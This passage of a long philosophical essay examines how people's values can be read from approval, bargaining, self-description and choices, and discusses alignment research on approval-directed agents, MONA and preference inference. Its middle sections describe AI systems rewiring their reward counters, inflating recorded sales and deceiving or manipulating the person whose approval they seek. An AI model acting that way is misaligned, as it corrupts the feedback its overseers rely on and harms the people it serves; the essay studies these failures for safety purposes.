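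If values are abstractions, we shouldn't expect the musician to have an exact weight unless something she thinks, feels or does depends on it. She could still have one without knowing it. That is hard to rule out from her hesitation alone, since people hesitate both when they don't know a weight and when there isn't one.

She may take the orchestra job anyway, and choosing it may create a preference she didn't have before. Psychologists call preferences constructed when people work them out in response to a question, so that the wording or form of the question affects the answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a famous example in the early 1970s. They offered people one bet with a high chance of a small win and another with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one, probably because naming a price made them think about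 the money they could win. Neither answer is obviously their real preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe constructing a preference as putting one's values on a common scale, which people sometimes refuse to do. They therefore think that learning a single reward function from someone's choices makes sense only in narrow tasks where that person is willing to use such a scale. A shopper comparing printers probably is, but the musician may not be. She can still decide well by thinking about which life she wants to commit herself to.

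### Values as terms of trade

A bargainer has to compare things on a common scale, at least roughly, because she must decide how much of one to accept in exchange for another. The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known theory of what two such people should agree on. He required that the agreement leave no way to make one of them better off without making the other worse off, that it treat them alike if their positions are alike, that it not depend on the units in which either measures utility, and that it stay the same if options they would have rejected are removed. The only rule that satisfies all four requirements picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two people's gains, where each person's gain is the utility of the agreement minus the utility of having no agreement.

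Suppose a workshop is available for 10 hours a week, and if Tom and Maya can't agree on how to divide the time, the owner will give it to someone else. Tom gets x hours and Maya gets the remaining 10 − x. Tom's utility is x, so every hour is worth the same to him. Maya's utility is √(10 − x), so each extra hour is worth less to her than the one before. If they don't agree, each has a utility of 0.

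Nash's rule maximises x√(10 − x), which is greatest when 1/x = 1/(2(10 − x)), or x = 6.67. Tom gets 6.67 hours and Maya gets 3.33. The two sides of the equation are the percentage rates at which Tom's utility rises and Maya's falls as time shifts to Tom. At an equal split, these rates are 20% and 10% per hour, so the rule gives Tom more time. At 6.67 and 3.33 hours, both rates are 15% per hour.

Maya now has a reason to misstate her preferences. If she convinces Tom that every hour is worth the same to her, the rule maximises x(10 − x) and she gets 5 hours, which raises her true utility from about 1.83 to 2.24. She gains by hiding how quickly extra hours lose value to her. If she claims a utility of (10 − x)ᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, she gets 10a/(1 + a) hours, so the larger the a she can get Tom to believe, the more time she gets. She would gain nothing by claiming that workshop time matters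 to her a hundred times as much as she had let on, because multiplying all her utilities by 100 changes only the units.

The agreement also depends on more than what they each want from the workshop. Suppose Tom finds another workshop that is worth as much to him as 4 hours in this one. His gain is now x − 4, and if Maya is honest, the rule gives him 8 hours and leaves her 2. Someone who inferred her values from the agreement would think she had lost interest in the workshop, although only Tom's alternatives have changed.

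Real negotiators don't multiply utilities. Nash's theory also assumes that they know each other's utility functions, and Maya exploits that assumption. But the example shows why the values people state in bargaining are poor evidence of what they weigh in private. Maya's claim falsely describes how she feels about the fifth hour, yet it has the effect she wants on the negotiation.

### Values that people refuse to trade

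Some people respond to an offer by rejecting the idea of trading at all. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required the participants' side to give up something important, such as land, sovereignty over East Jerusalem or the refugees' right of return. All the participants opposed the compromises. Some, including 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students, also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify one. Ginges and colleagues call these people moral absolutists and say they hold the issue as a sacred value.

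The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a deal. In one set, some settlers read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, take in no refugees and accept a Palestinian state. Others read the same deal plus a US payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The rest read the first version plus a promise that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to many of them. This concession was largely symbolic, since Israel would take in no refugees in any version.

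The added benefits made participants who opposed compromise but weren't absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as a bargaining model predicts, but they made absolutists angrier and more supportive of it. The symbolic concessions made absolutists less angry and, in most comparisons, less supportive of violence. Among students, for example, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half. The concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so absolutists probably weren't just revising their estimate of what they would get.

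Ginges and colleagues deny that sacred values are infinitely valuable to the people who hold them, pointing out that people weigh sacred values against one another. Whether people will compromise on a sacred value seems to depend on what they are offered in return. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman as saying that talks about the right of return could begin if Israel apologised for 1948, a concession that money couldn't have bought from him.

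A defender of utility functions could reply that the money changed the outcome. Giving up land for peace and selling it are different acts, and somebody might rank selling lower. A utility function that treats them as separate outcomes would fit the absolutists' answers, but it would help a negotiator only if she already knew which offers would feel like a sale.

The surveys measured reactions to imaginary deals, and refusing to name a price is also a good bargaining tactic, so some absolutists may have been taking a public stand. Some psychologists had called such values "pseudosacred" because people in earlier laboratory studies found ways to compromise on them. The survey participants, however, had real homes and claims at stake. *What Sustains Wars*, a later discussion of the research, still concludes that business-like negotiation would probably fail with the most committed fighters,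 though it grants that much of the competition for power and resources may involve ordinary calculation.

### Values as a description of oneself

People also state their values when they aren't bargaining. "I am someone who keeps promises" may summarise the speaker's past behaviour, but it can also be a resolution, and making it may help the speaker keep promises. A person can use such a description to decide what to be ashamed of, which friends to keep and which offers to reject without considering them.

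People's descriptions of their own values can be badly wrong about how they act. Martin and Lembo recall that in the American South of the 1940s, white landowners told the economist Gunnar Myrdal, apparently in earnest, how much they valued honesty. The same men boasted of cheating black people. They might have been sincere if "honesty" described an ideal they admired, but it didn't describe how they did business. Using different values for different purposes is a mistake only when someone presents the values that suit one purpose as if they also served another. A landowner would make this mistake if he cited his love of honesty to show that his tenants could trust him.

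The best-known experiments on how much people know about what they themselves think are by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including swaps that people said afterwards they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

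People's explanations for faces they hadn't chosen were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for faces they had chosen. Some people mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, which can't have been why they made the original choice. Others praised a smile while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling, so some trace of the original choice had survived. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

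Few people care deeply about which of two strangers' faces they prefer, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned the page, a slip of paper with two of the original statements came off, leaving statements that meant the opposite next to the old ratings. The experimenters then asked people to read these answers aloud and explain them.

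People immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and nearly half of the reversed issues. Overall, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The more strongly people had rated a statement, the more likely they were to notice its reversal, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice reversals than others.

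Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that the effects can last. They had 140 students rate political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of each student's answers to the other side of the scale. The students corrected only half of these changes. A week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among students who had to explain their answers than among those who only had to confirm them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

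Someone who defends an answer she never gave may be wrong about what she thinks, or she may have changed her mind on seeing the false answer. In the second case, she reports her new opinion correctly and is wrong only about having held it all along. The lasting shifts suggest that at least some people do change their minds, and that describing one's values can help to create them. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) similarly found that when people mistakenly rejected an outcome they had wanted, doing so changed their later preferences. The researchers mention a need to be consistent as one possible explanation.

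The most serious challenge to these experiments is that people may notice a swap without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computerised version with 64 people. Participants reported 56% of the swaps when choosing between colour photographs and 60% when choosing between faces. When the researchers explained the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped, participants identified 83% of the photograph swaps they hadn't mentioned, but only 29% of the face swaps. Many said they had thought they'd pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned, which Grassi and colleagues interpret as surprise, although an earlier team that found a similar pattern attributed it to mental effort.

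Memory is an imperfect test of what people noticed. In the experiment with faces, participants later failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had reported at the time, so the figure of 29% may well be too low. But people who have just learned about a trick may also guess, or remember more suspicion than they felt. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to the versions with cards and paper, where participants can't attribute a swap to a computer, but they expect that some people notice those swaps without saying so.

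I think the challenge weakens the claim that people don't know what they have just chosen more than it weakens the claim that people can talk themselves into an opinion. Someone who notices that an answer isn't the one she gave, but defends it anyway, may end up believing her own arguments. Whether or not people notice the change, the experiments don't show that a person could lose a central commitment this way. They changed isolated answers, and Strandberg and colleagues cite a long-term study in which people's party loyalties stayed much the same for almost four decades.

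### Ana described three ways

In deciding about the village, Ana weighs her father's illness, the pleasure of baking, the exhaustion of nursing and the job she would be leaving. When she is calm, she gives her father's care the most weight. Her fifteen years of staying away may help someone predict what she will do, but they don't have to be among her reasons.

Her values can also be described by what she would trade. By approving the plan, she accepts losing her flat and her job, and being tired much of the time, in return for the bakery and care for her father. This shows that the exchange is acceptable to her, but not how much more she would give up. She might happily pay a nurse to take over three nights a week, yet be furious if a relative offered her money to stay away. When she sells the flat, she may tell the buyer that she is in no hurry to leave the city, which would be bad evidence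 of how much she wants to go.

If someone asked Ana what she stands for, she might say that she is a daughter who looks after her father. This would be hard to defend as a description of the past fifteen years, but it could be a sincere statement of what she intends to be, and saying it might make her more likely to go and to stay. The adviser should therefore be careful about asking her to explain why she likes the plan. If she likes it more a week later, her explanation may be part of the reason.

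## What present approval of a plan shows

If explaining a plan can make Ana like it more, her approval is less firm than it looks. Her approval is still the obvious place to start, and it avoids some of the problems that the alternatives have.

One argument for acting on Ana's approval is that it respects her. Respect is a reason to let her decide even if she decides badly, so it doesn't show that the plan is good. She will do the nursing and give up the flat, and an adviser who acts on her approval treats her as the person entitled to decide. If he uses another standard, he has to tell her what is good for her based on a theory that may be wrong.

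The adviser can also ask her whether she approves and have an answer the same day. To find out what fifteen years of choices imply, or what she would think after long reflection, he has to build a model of her, and another reasonable model may give a different answer. He has to interpret her reply too, since she may be answering out of politeness or may have misread a page, but he can usually clear that up by asking again.

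Present approval has a further advantage when a plan would change the person judging it. Suppose the adviser added a drug to the plan that would make Ana love village life. Five years later, she would rate the plan very highly because of the drug. Today she can consider the drug before it affects her, and refuse it. AI researchers have studied this advantage most closely, because a capable system rewarded for people's approval may find ways to get it that people would object to.

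### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building machines that choose actions by the approval they expect, which he called approval-directed agents. Most people who worried about advanced AI at the time assumed that it would pursue goals and asked how to give it the right ones. In Christiano's description, a machine called Arthur works for a man called Hugh. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give that action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

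Arthur plays the chess moves that Hugh would think are good, whereas a goal-directed machine plays the moves that win, even when Hugh can't see their point. An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur plays. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does a careless job, and Hugh will probably notice. Hugh also doesn't have to decide everything in advance, because Arthur will do what Hugh would approve of in whatever situation comes up.

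How Hugh rates actions can change what Arthur does. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh's ratings instead reflect the stakes, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for the detour and 0 for a collapse, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.995 to 0.99. A plain yes from Ana has the same defect as Hugh's ones and zeros. The adviser can learn from it that she prefers going to staying, but not how much she would lose if that preference turned out to be wrong.

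### Judging a plan before it changes the judge

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, compared Christiano's idea to the solution of a simpler problem called wireheading, in which a system gets its reward by tampering with the reward's source. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a point whenever a counter inside it registers a clean room. If the robot chooses the plan that it predicts will earn the most points, it may choose to rewire the counter. Its designers can prevent this by having it score each imagined future with the counter as it works today. A future with a rewired counter and dirty rooms would then score zero.

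Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the score depends on what a person likes, because a system can often manipulate that too. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, describes the parallel in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's family of methods for building such agents, which Byrnes doubts would work well.) An agent that maximises a person's future evaluation will deceive or manipulate that person if doing so raises the evaluation. If the agent instead judges its plans by the person's present evaluation, the plan "brainwash the human" should get a low score, because the person hasn't been brainwashed yet.

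Suppose Ana's adviser considers a second version of the village plan, in which he secretly intercepts letters from her city friends so that she settles in faster. In five years, Ana would rate the honest version 7 out of 10 and the deceptive one 9. Today she would rate them 8 and 1. The adviser would intercept the letters if he were trying to maximise her later rating, but not if he went by her present one.

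Present approval doesn't protect Ana from manipulation that happens while she is judging. An adviser who could test thousands of descriptions of a plan on a simulated Ana might find one that won her over by its wording alone. The plan itself might not affect her mind at all, because the description would already have persuaded her. How well present approval protects her also depends on what she is asked to judge. If the adviser asks about the move to the village and never mentions the letters, she can't object to them.

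One of two difficulties Demski raises for approval-directed agents is whether anyone can trust a learned model of human evaluation. Byrnes explains why a machine would need such a model. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and a useful machine might need billions or trillions of evaluations. No human could make them all, so the machine has to consult a learned model, which may evaluate plans differently from the person it represents.

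Like any model of a person, the stand-in is reliable only over a limited range, but its predictions are easier to check than those of a model of someone's values. The adviser can test his prediction that Ana will approve of selling the flat by asking her. It is much less clear what would show him to be wrong if he predicted that the sale serves her deepest values.

Demski's other difficulty is that systems that plan ahead have an obvious advantage over an agent that seeks approval for one action at a time. Byrnes restates this as a problem about what the judge understands. A machine inventing new nanotechnology might explore an idea that its supervisor has never heard of, and a faithful imitation of the supervisor would have no basis for rating it. Ana's adviser doesn't face this problem with the bakery, but if the plan depended on a tax scheme that only he could understand, her approval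 would show little more than that she trusted him.

*MONA* (2025) proposes a way of training AI systems that accepts some of this limitation in return for safety. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to set up a reward several steps in advance. Under MONA, the system gets credit only for the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. For example, a system might first choose how a shop records its sales and later earn reward for high recorded sales. Ordinary training might teach it to choose a method that makes sales easy to inflate. Under MONA, it gains nothing from that choice unless the overseer thinks the method is good.

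The overseer therefore supplies the foresight, and a strategy the overseer can't understand earns no extra reward. The system could still learn to take a single action that looks better to the overseer than it is. *MONA* describes this as the easier problem.

### Pride and imagined approval

Nobody has built a powerful machine that works the way Arthur does, but Byrnes thinks people sometimes work that way. He describes a man called Alex who takes pride in being honest. Alex greatly admires someone, also called Hugh, who he believes prizes honesty. A few words of praise from Hugh would delight Alex, but he doesn't want to get them by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest, even if he is sure the trick would work. Hugh would be impressed afterwards, but while Alex is deciding what to do, he imagines Hugh being appalled by the idea.

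Byrnes attributes this to a hypothetical innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which gives people a burst of pleasure when they see themselves as the kind of person someone they admire would want them to be. The drive is one influence among several, so Alex may play the trick anyway. But Byrnes says that some people act on this kind of pride even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that those they care about most will despise them for it, so they can't be doing it to win approval later. If he is right, an intelligent mind can reject a plan to deceive someone because it imagines that person disapproving of the plan.

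A commenter on the post objected that no feedback corrects imagined approval when it diverges from what is good. Byrnes had pointed out that the admired person can be a religious figure or a cartoon character, and neither can tell Alex that he has misunderstood them. Byrnes replied that he was looking for things brains can do, not offering a plan for making AI safe, and that even a few people who sometimes act this way show that brains can do it.

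That reply doesn't answer the objection. A living Hugh might correct some of Alex's errors, for instance by explaining that he tells kind lies to the dying, but he could correct only errors about what he approves of. If Hugh were wrong about lying to the dying, his feedback would make Alex copy the mistake more accurately. Similarly, Ana's adviser can keep track of what she approves of by asking her often, but he can't learn from her answers whether it is good.

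### Aiming at approval and aiming at what it is about

Alex Turner, one of the two originators of shard theory, argued in 2022 that designers shouldn't make machines aim at anyone's approval, present or future. He imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or she could make him care about working hard. Either way, he might do his homework at first. But as a son who cares about her judgement gets cleverer, he will search for the plan he expects her to rate most highly, which may be one that exploits her blind spots. A son who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such plans, because fooling his mother wouldn't help him work hard.

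Turner's argument also applies when the machine can't influence the judge. Suppose a machine looks for the plan that Albert Einstein would rate most highly. It can't brainwash Einstein, because he is dead, but it can still look for plans he would overrate.

A wide search tends to find overrated plans even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a judge's ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, and she compares one good plan worth 7 with ten mediocre plans worth 5 each. The highest rating among the mediocre plans will average about 6.5, so the good plan will get the top rating more often than not. With 1,000 mediocre plans, their highest rating will average about 8.2, and the good plan will usually lose to an overrated one. This effect is called the optimiser's curse and is closely related to Goodhart's law.

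Turner accepts some uses of judgement. Someone who thinks of a few ways to spend the day and picks the one that feels best is in little danger, because she isn't searching for whatever plan would make her feel best about it. He also allows that approval-directed agents choose among actions, which are far fewer than plans, and that a short list of actions is unlikely to include one that fools the judge. But advisers like Ana's typically write paragraphs of English, and if an action can be as complex as three such paragraphs, he expects a smart agent to find one that does fool the judge.

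Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought this was an important argument but asked what the alternative was. Somebody has to instil a love of hard work in the son, and could easily instil something slightly different, such as a love of challenging tasks that require hard work. He might then enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, a trainer who wants a machine to make diamonds might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the machine for them, and end up with a machine that pursues pictures. To prevent this, the trainer has to evaluate correctly what the machine does in training, which takes much the same skill as judging plans reliably.

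Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, but both will probably do well at school. Shah's point was that the dangerous errors are of a different kind from these small variations, as when a machine pursues pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds.

They also disagree about how many problems each design raises. One participant who sided with Turner counted two for a machine that aims at approval, because the designers must get it to care about the judge's verdicts and must also find a judge that no plan can fool. The participant counted only one for a machine that cares directly about diamonds, which is giving it the right concern. Shah thought both problems come from the difficulty of evaluating plans accurately, so solving that would make either design safe. The participant still found Turner's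 approach more promising on balance but agreed that this wasn't obvious. The argument rests on thought experiments, and it seems to depend mostly on whether instilling a value is easier than building a judge that withstands a search for its mistakes.

One of Shah's examples matters a great deal if values are abstractions. A machine that cares about diamonds finds that it can save energy by letting in some impurities, and then has to work out how impure a stone can be and still be a diamond. Ordinary use of the word may not settle this, because jewellers never needed it to. Ana's concern for her father's care could raise similar questions, such as whether hiring a nurse and living next door would count as caring for him. An adviser who ignored her approval and aimed directly at "her father's care" would have to answer such questions, and the sensible way would be to ask her.

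Turner's distinction is still relevant to approval, because Ana wants her father looked after and isn't aiming at her own approval of a plan. While deciding, she couldn't have settled the matter by checking whether she approved. She had to think about her father, the nursing and the bakery. This suggests that her approval is a verdict on how well the plan serves what she cares about. If so, it is evidence that the plan is good by her values, not what makes it good. Someone who thinks approval makes plans good could answer that there is no fact about how to weigh her father against her job until she reaches a verdict. On the abstraction view, that answer may be correct for close calls, but it is less plausible when one option is far better for everything she cares about and she turns it down in a bad mood.

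### Whether people prefer the plans that help them

If approval is evidence, we can ask how good that evidence is, at least where people agree on what a plan is for. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* with 126 people and 300 mathematics and trivia questions. AI language models wrote two step-by-step plans for answering each question. Participants saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. They then had three minutes to answer the question by following one of the two plans, picked at random, with the help of a calculator or a web search.

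The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. They combined accuracy and speed in a statistical model from educational testing to decide which plan in each pair was more helpful. The model estimates both each participant's skill and how difficult each question is under each plan, so a plan doesn't look good just because skilled people happened to get it.

The plan that most participants preferred was the more helpful one in 52.0% of the mathematics pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Participants also did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with one they had chosen, which suggests that they didn't know what suited them personally either. The language model GPT-4o, used as an outside judge, did little better, picking the more helpful plan in 58.7% of the mathematics pairs and 56.3% of the trivia pairs.

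Balepur and colleagues examined all 129 cases in which most participants preferred the less helpful plan. In one case, the problem was to find how many three-point shots a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, making 4 free throws and 5 two-point shots in each. The popular plan was to work with totals for all the games and divide at the end. The other plan was to calculate her average score first, which is 23 points a game. Subtracting 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point shots leaves 9, or three three-point shots. Everyone who followed this plan got the right answer, compared with 30% of those who followed the popular one. The researchers suggest that people preferred the more familiar method.

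For a trivia question about which sport the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand team, play, people preferred a plan that used a single search. When one participant tried it, the search tool led to an irrelevant page. The rejected plan used two smaller searches and worked every time. Participants could hardly have foreseen this by reading the plans. They also tended to prefer shorter plans and plans with fewer steps, although in mathematics neither feature predicted which plan would help.

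The study probably understates how well people judge plans. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the researchers must have mislabelled some pairs, and random mislabelling pushes measured agreement towards 50%. Both plans in a pair were also usually better than no plan, so participants often had to choose between two decent options. Ana's choice between the village and the city is much less close, but she can't check her plan against an answer key three minutes later, and her plan has far more steps that could go wrong.

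If people judge plans badly because they can't foresee the results, showing them the results should help. *RLHS* (2025) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. Raters usually respond to an answer as soon as they read it. With this method, they first see a simulation of what would happen if someone acted on it. In tests on three advisory tasks and in experiments with human participants, this made the AI's advice more useful than standard training did, while users' satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on the simulation being right, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss how causes interact in long processes with many stages, which presumably include moving to a village to open a bakery.

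With this kind of hindsight, the rater learns what would happen without living through it, so she judges the plan before it can change her tastes, unlike someone who approves of it afterward. This keeps the main advantage of present approval while giving her better information.

Both studies test for factual mistakes, not evaluative ones. People who chose the worse basketball plan wanted the right answer but were wrong about which plan would lead to it. The simulated outcomes in RLHS correct the same sort of error. Balepur and colleagues could score the plans only because they had decided in advance what counted as success. Even so, they warn that training systems only on what helps people could become paternalistic. Ana already has accurate predictions, so she would learn nothing new about the results from a simulation. To score her plan as the researchers scored theirs, somebody would have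 to settle the question in dispute, which is how much her father's care counts against her exhaustion.

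## Preferences implied by behaviour

One way to judge how much caring for her father matters to Ana is to look at what she has given up for him. By the standard of behaviour, a plan is bad if it goes against the preferences a person's choices show. Ana has turned down shorter hours and easy chances to visit home for fifteen years, so this standard seems to favour the city. Part of its appeal is that people give something up when they choose. Ana lost time with her father each time she refused, whereas she gives up nothing by saying yes to an adviser.

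### What a choice reveals

The economist Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference from 1938 onwards to describe consumers without assuming anything about their feelings. Under the theory, if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she counts as preferring the one she bought.

Someone's choices can reveal her preferences only if they are consistent. At a minimum, if she picks A when she could have had B, she must never pick B when she could have had A. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose bread costs £2 a loaf and apples cost £1 each. A shopper spends £10 on 3 loaves and 4 apples, although she could have bought 2 loaves and 5 apples for £9. The next week, bread costs £1 and apples cost £2. If she now spends £12 on 2 loaves and 5 apples, she breaks the axiom, because 3 loaves and 4 apples would have cost only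 £11. Her choices then imply that she prefers each basket to the other.

Amartya Sen's polite dinner guest, who took the medium apple when there were three but the small one when there were two, breaks the condition too. Sen also described a simpler case, in which the guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, though he would have taken an apple if there had been two. An observer who saw only the bowl with one apple might conclude that he doesn't like apples, when he would love one but thinks it rude to take the last.

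An economist can make the guest's choices consistent by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if every feature of a situation becomes part of the option, each option is available in only one situation, and past choices give no guidance about new ones.

They suggest asking which features would survive if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red when a planner picks it for you, so the planner can learn from the colour you would have chosen. Features that concern the act of choosing may not survive. If the host puts the last apple on the guest's plate, the guest gets it without being rude, and his earlier refusal was a poor guide to whether he would enjoy it. Some of Ana's refusals may be like this. She could have turned down shorter hours because accepting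 them would have looked lazy, not because she wanted to work longer.

### A planner and a reward

Even perfectly consistent choices don't determine what a person wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the formal proof behind Steiner's remark about his driving. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a reward and a planner. The reward is a set of numbers for how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner turns those wants into actions, and includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits a person if the planner, given the reward, produces everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict all her actions, so watching her for longer wouldn't help.

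Suppose Ana faces one choice, whether to accept shorter hours, and she refuses. If she is rational and takes the option with the higher reward, the reward could be 1 for refusing and 0 for accepting. If she is anti-rational and always takes the option with the lower reward, the reward could be −1 for refusing and 0 for accepting. If she refuses regardless of rewards, the reward for each option could be anything, including 0 for both.

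If we consider only which option she prefers, there are four possible planners:

| Planner | If she prefers refusing | If she prefers accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the preferred option | refuses | accepts |
| Takes the other option | accepts | refuses |
| Always refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Always accepts | accepts | accepts |

"Refuses" appears twice in each column, so an observer who starts with no view about which planner Ana has, and who thinks either preference equally likely, will still think them equally likely after seeing her refuse. The same is true of longer records. For any reward, some planner turns it into exactly what Ana did over fifteen years, and the number of such planners is the same for every reward.

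Asking Ana what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. If she were anti-rational, she would give the wrong answer as reliably as she made the wrong choice.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for everything Ana would do takes a million bits. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits her gives her behaviour, so the program for such a pair can't be much shorter than a million bits.

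Some absurd pairs are hardly any longer. A planner that ignores rewards needs only the program for Ana's behaviour and an instruction to follow it. Another short pair combines a rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for everything else, which implies that she has never made a mistake.

An observer can also negate both the planner and the reward in any pair, which adds only a few bits. The explanation that Ana loves her career and pursues it well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that she hates it and is as bad as possible at avoiding it.

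The pair most people would find sensible combines ordinary wants with ordinary human errors. It is probably more complex than the absurd pairs because it has to specify the size of every error. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the sensible pair long, but they don't prove it. Their result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses the sensible pair in a single character. They assume a "reasonable" language, but nobody has settled what that means.

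These gaps matter less than they might seem to, because the minus-sign argument doesn't require the sensible pair to be long. That argument is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to determine whether Ana's refusals served her wishes or defeated them.

### Assumptions that break the tie

In everyday life, people have little trouble telling what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and argue that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. One example is David Lewis's principle of charity, which tells interpreters to expect beliefs and desires like their own.

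The most common model in AI research makes a more precise assumption. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, it treats people as noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often but not always. With two options, the probability of choosing the first is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the person values the first option and β is how reliably she acts on her values. If β = 1 and d = 2.2, she chooses the first option about 90% of the time. The probability is the same if β = −1 and d = −2.2, which describes someone who prefers the second option but tends to choose the one she values less. Researchers rule out that possibility by requiring β to be positive, which is sensible but doesn't come from the data.

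The assumption strongly affects what an observer would conclude about Ana. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on whether she prefers her working life to seeing more of her father, and assumes she has a 90% chance of acting on her preference each year. After one refusal, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of work, and after fifteen they are 9¹⁵ to 1, or about 200 trillion to 1.

That calculation assumes that any mistakes are independent. If Ana is afraid of going home, one fear could explain all fifteen refusals, and the observer would learn little more from all of them than from the first. Armstrong and Mindermann point out more generally that people's errors are systematic, so a model that allows only for random noise will treat a repeated error as a preference.

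Looking inside a person might help us infer their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one hand of Bob's could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want to win his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If we could see that her decision depended on calculating the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which process in her brain was that calculation. We could instead watch how she plays when she already knows Bob's hand, though we would be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

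So behaviour alone can't serve as the standard. Whoever applies the standard to Ana must also judge which of her choices were mistakes, and if that judgement comes from assumptions that people share, the result no longer depends only on her choices.

### Ranking only what choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel avoid this problem by not asking what lies behind a choice. They think choices can guide an adviser simply because they are choices. People's choices conflict, so Bernheim and Rangel propose to rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

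*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a 1990 experiment that produced a conflict of this kind. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. The median was $7.12 among students who were given the mug first and then asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from that which valuation is wrong.

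A single student with both valuations would choose the mug over $2 and $8 over the mug, whether or not she already had the mug. Bernheim and Rangel would therefore rank the mug above $2 and below $8. If offered $5, she would keep a mug she already had but would otherwise choose the money, so they would rank neither the mug nor $5 above the other.

They prove that rankings of this kind are never circular. They also prove that an adviser who uses the criterion never overrules a choice, meaning that if the person picks an option in any situation that counts, no alternative available there ranks above it. Any other criterion with this property makes fewer comparisons.

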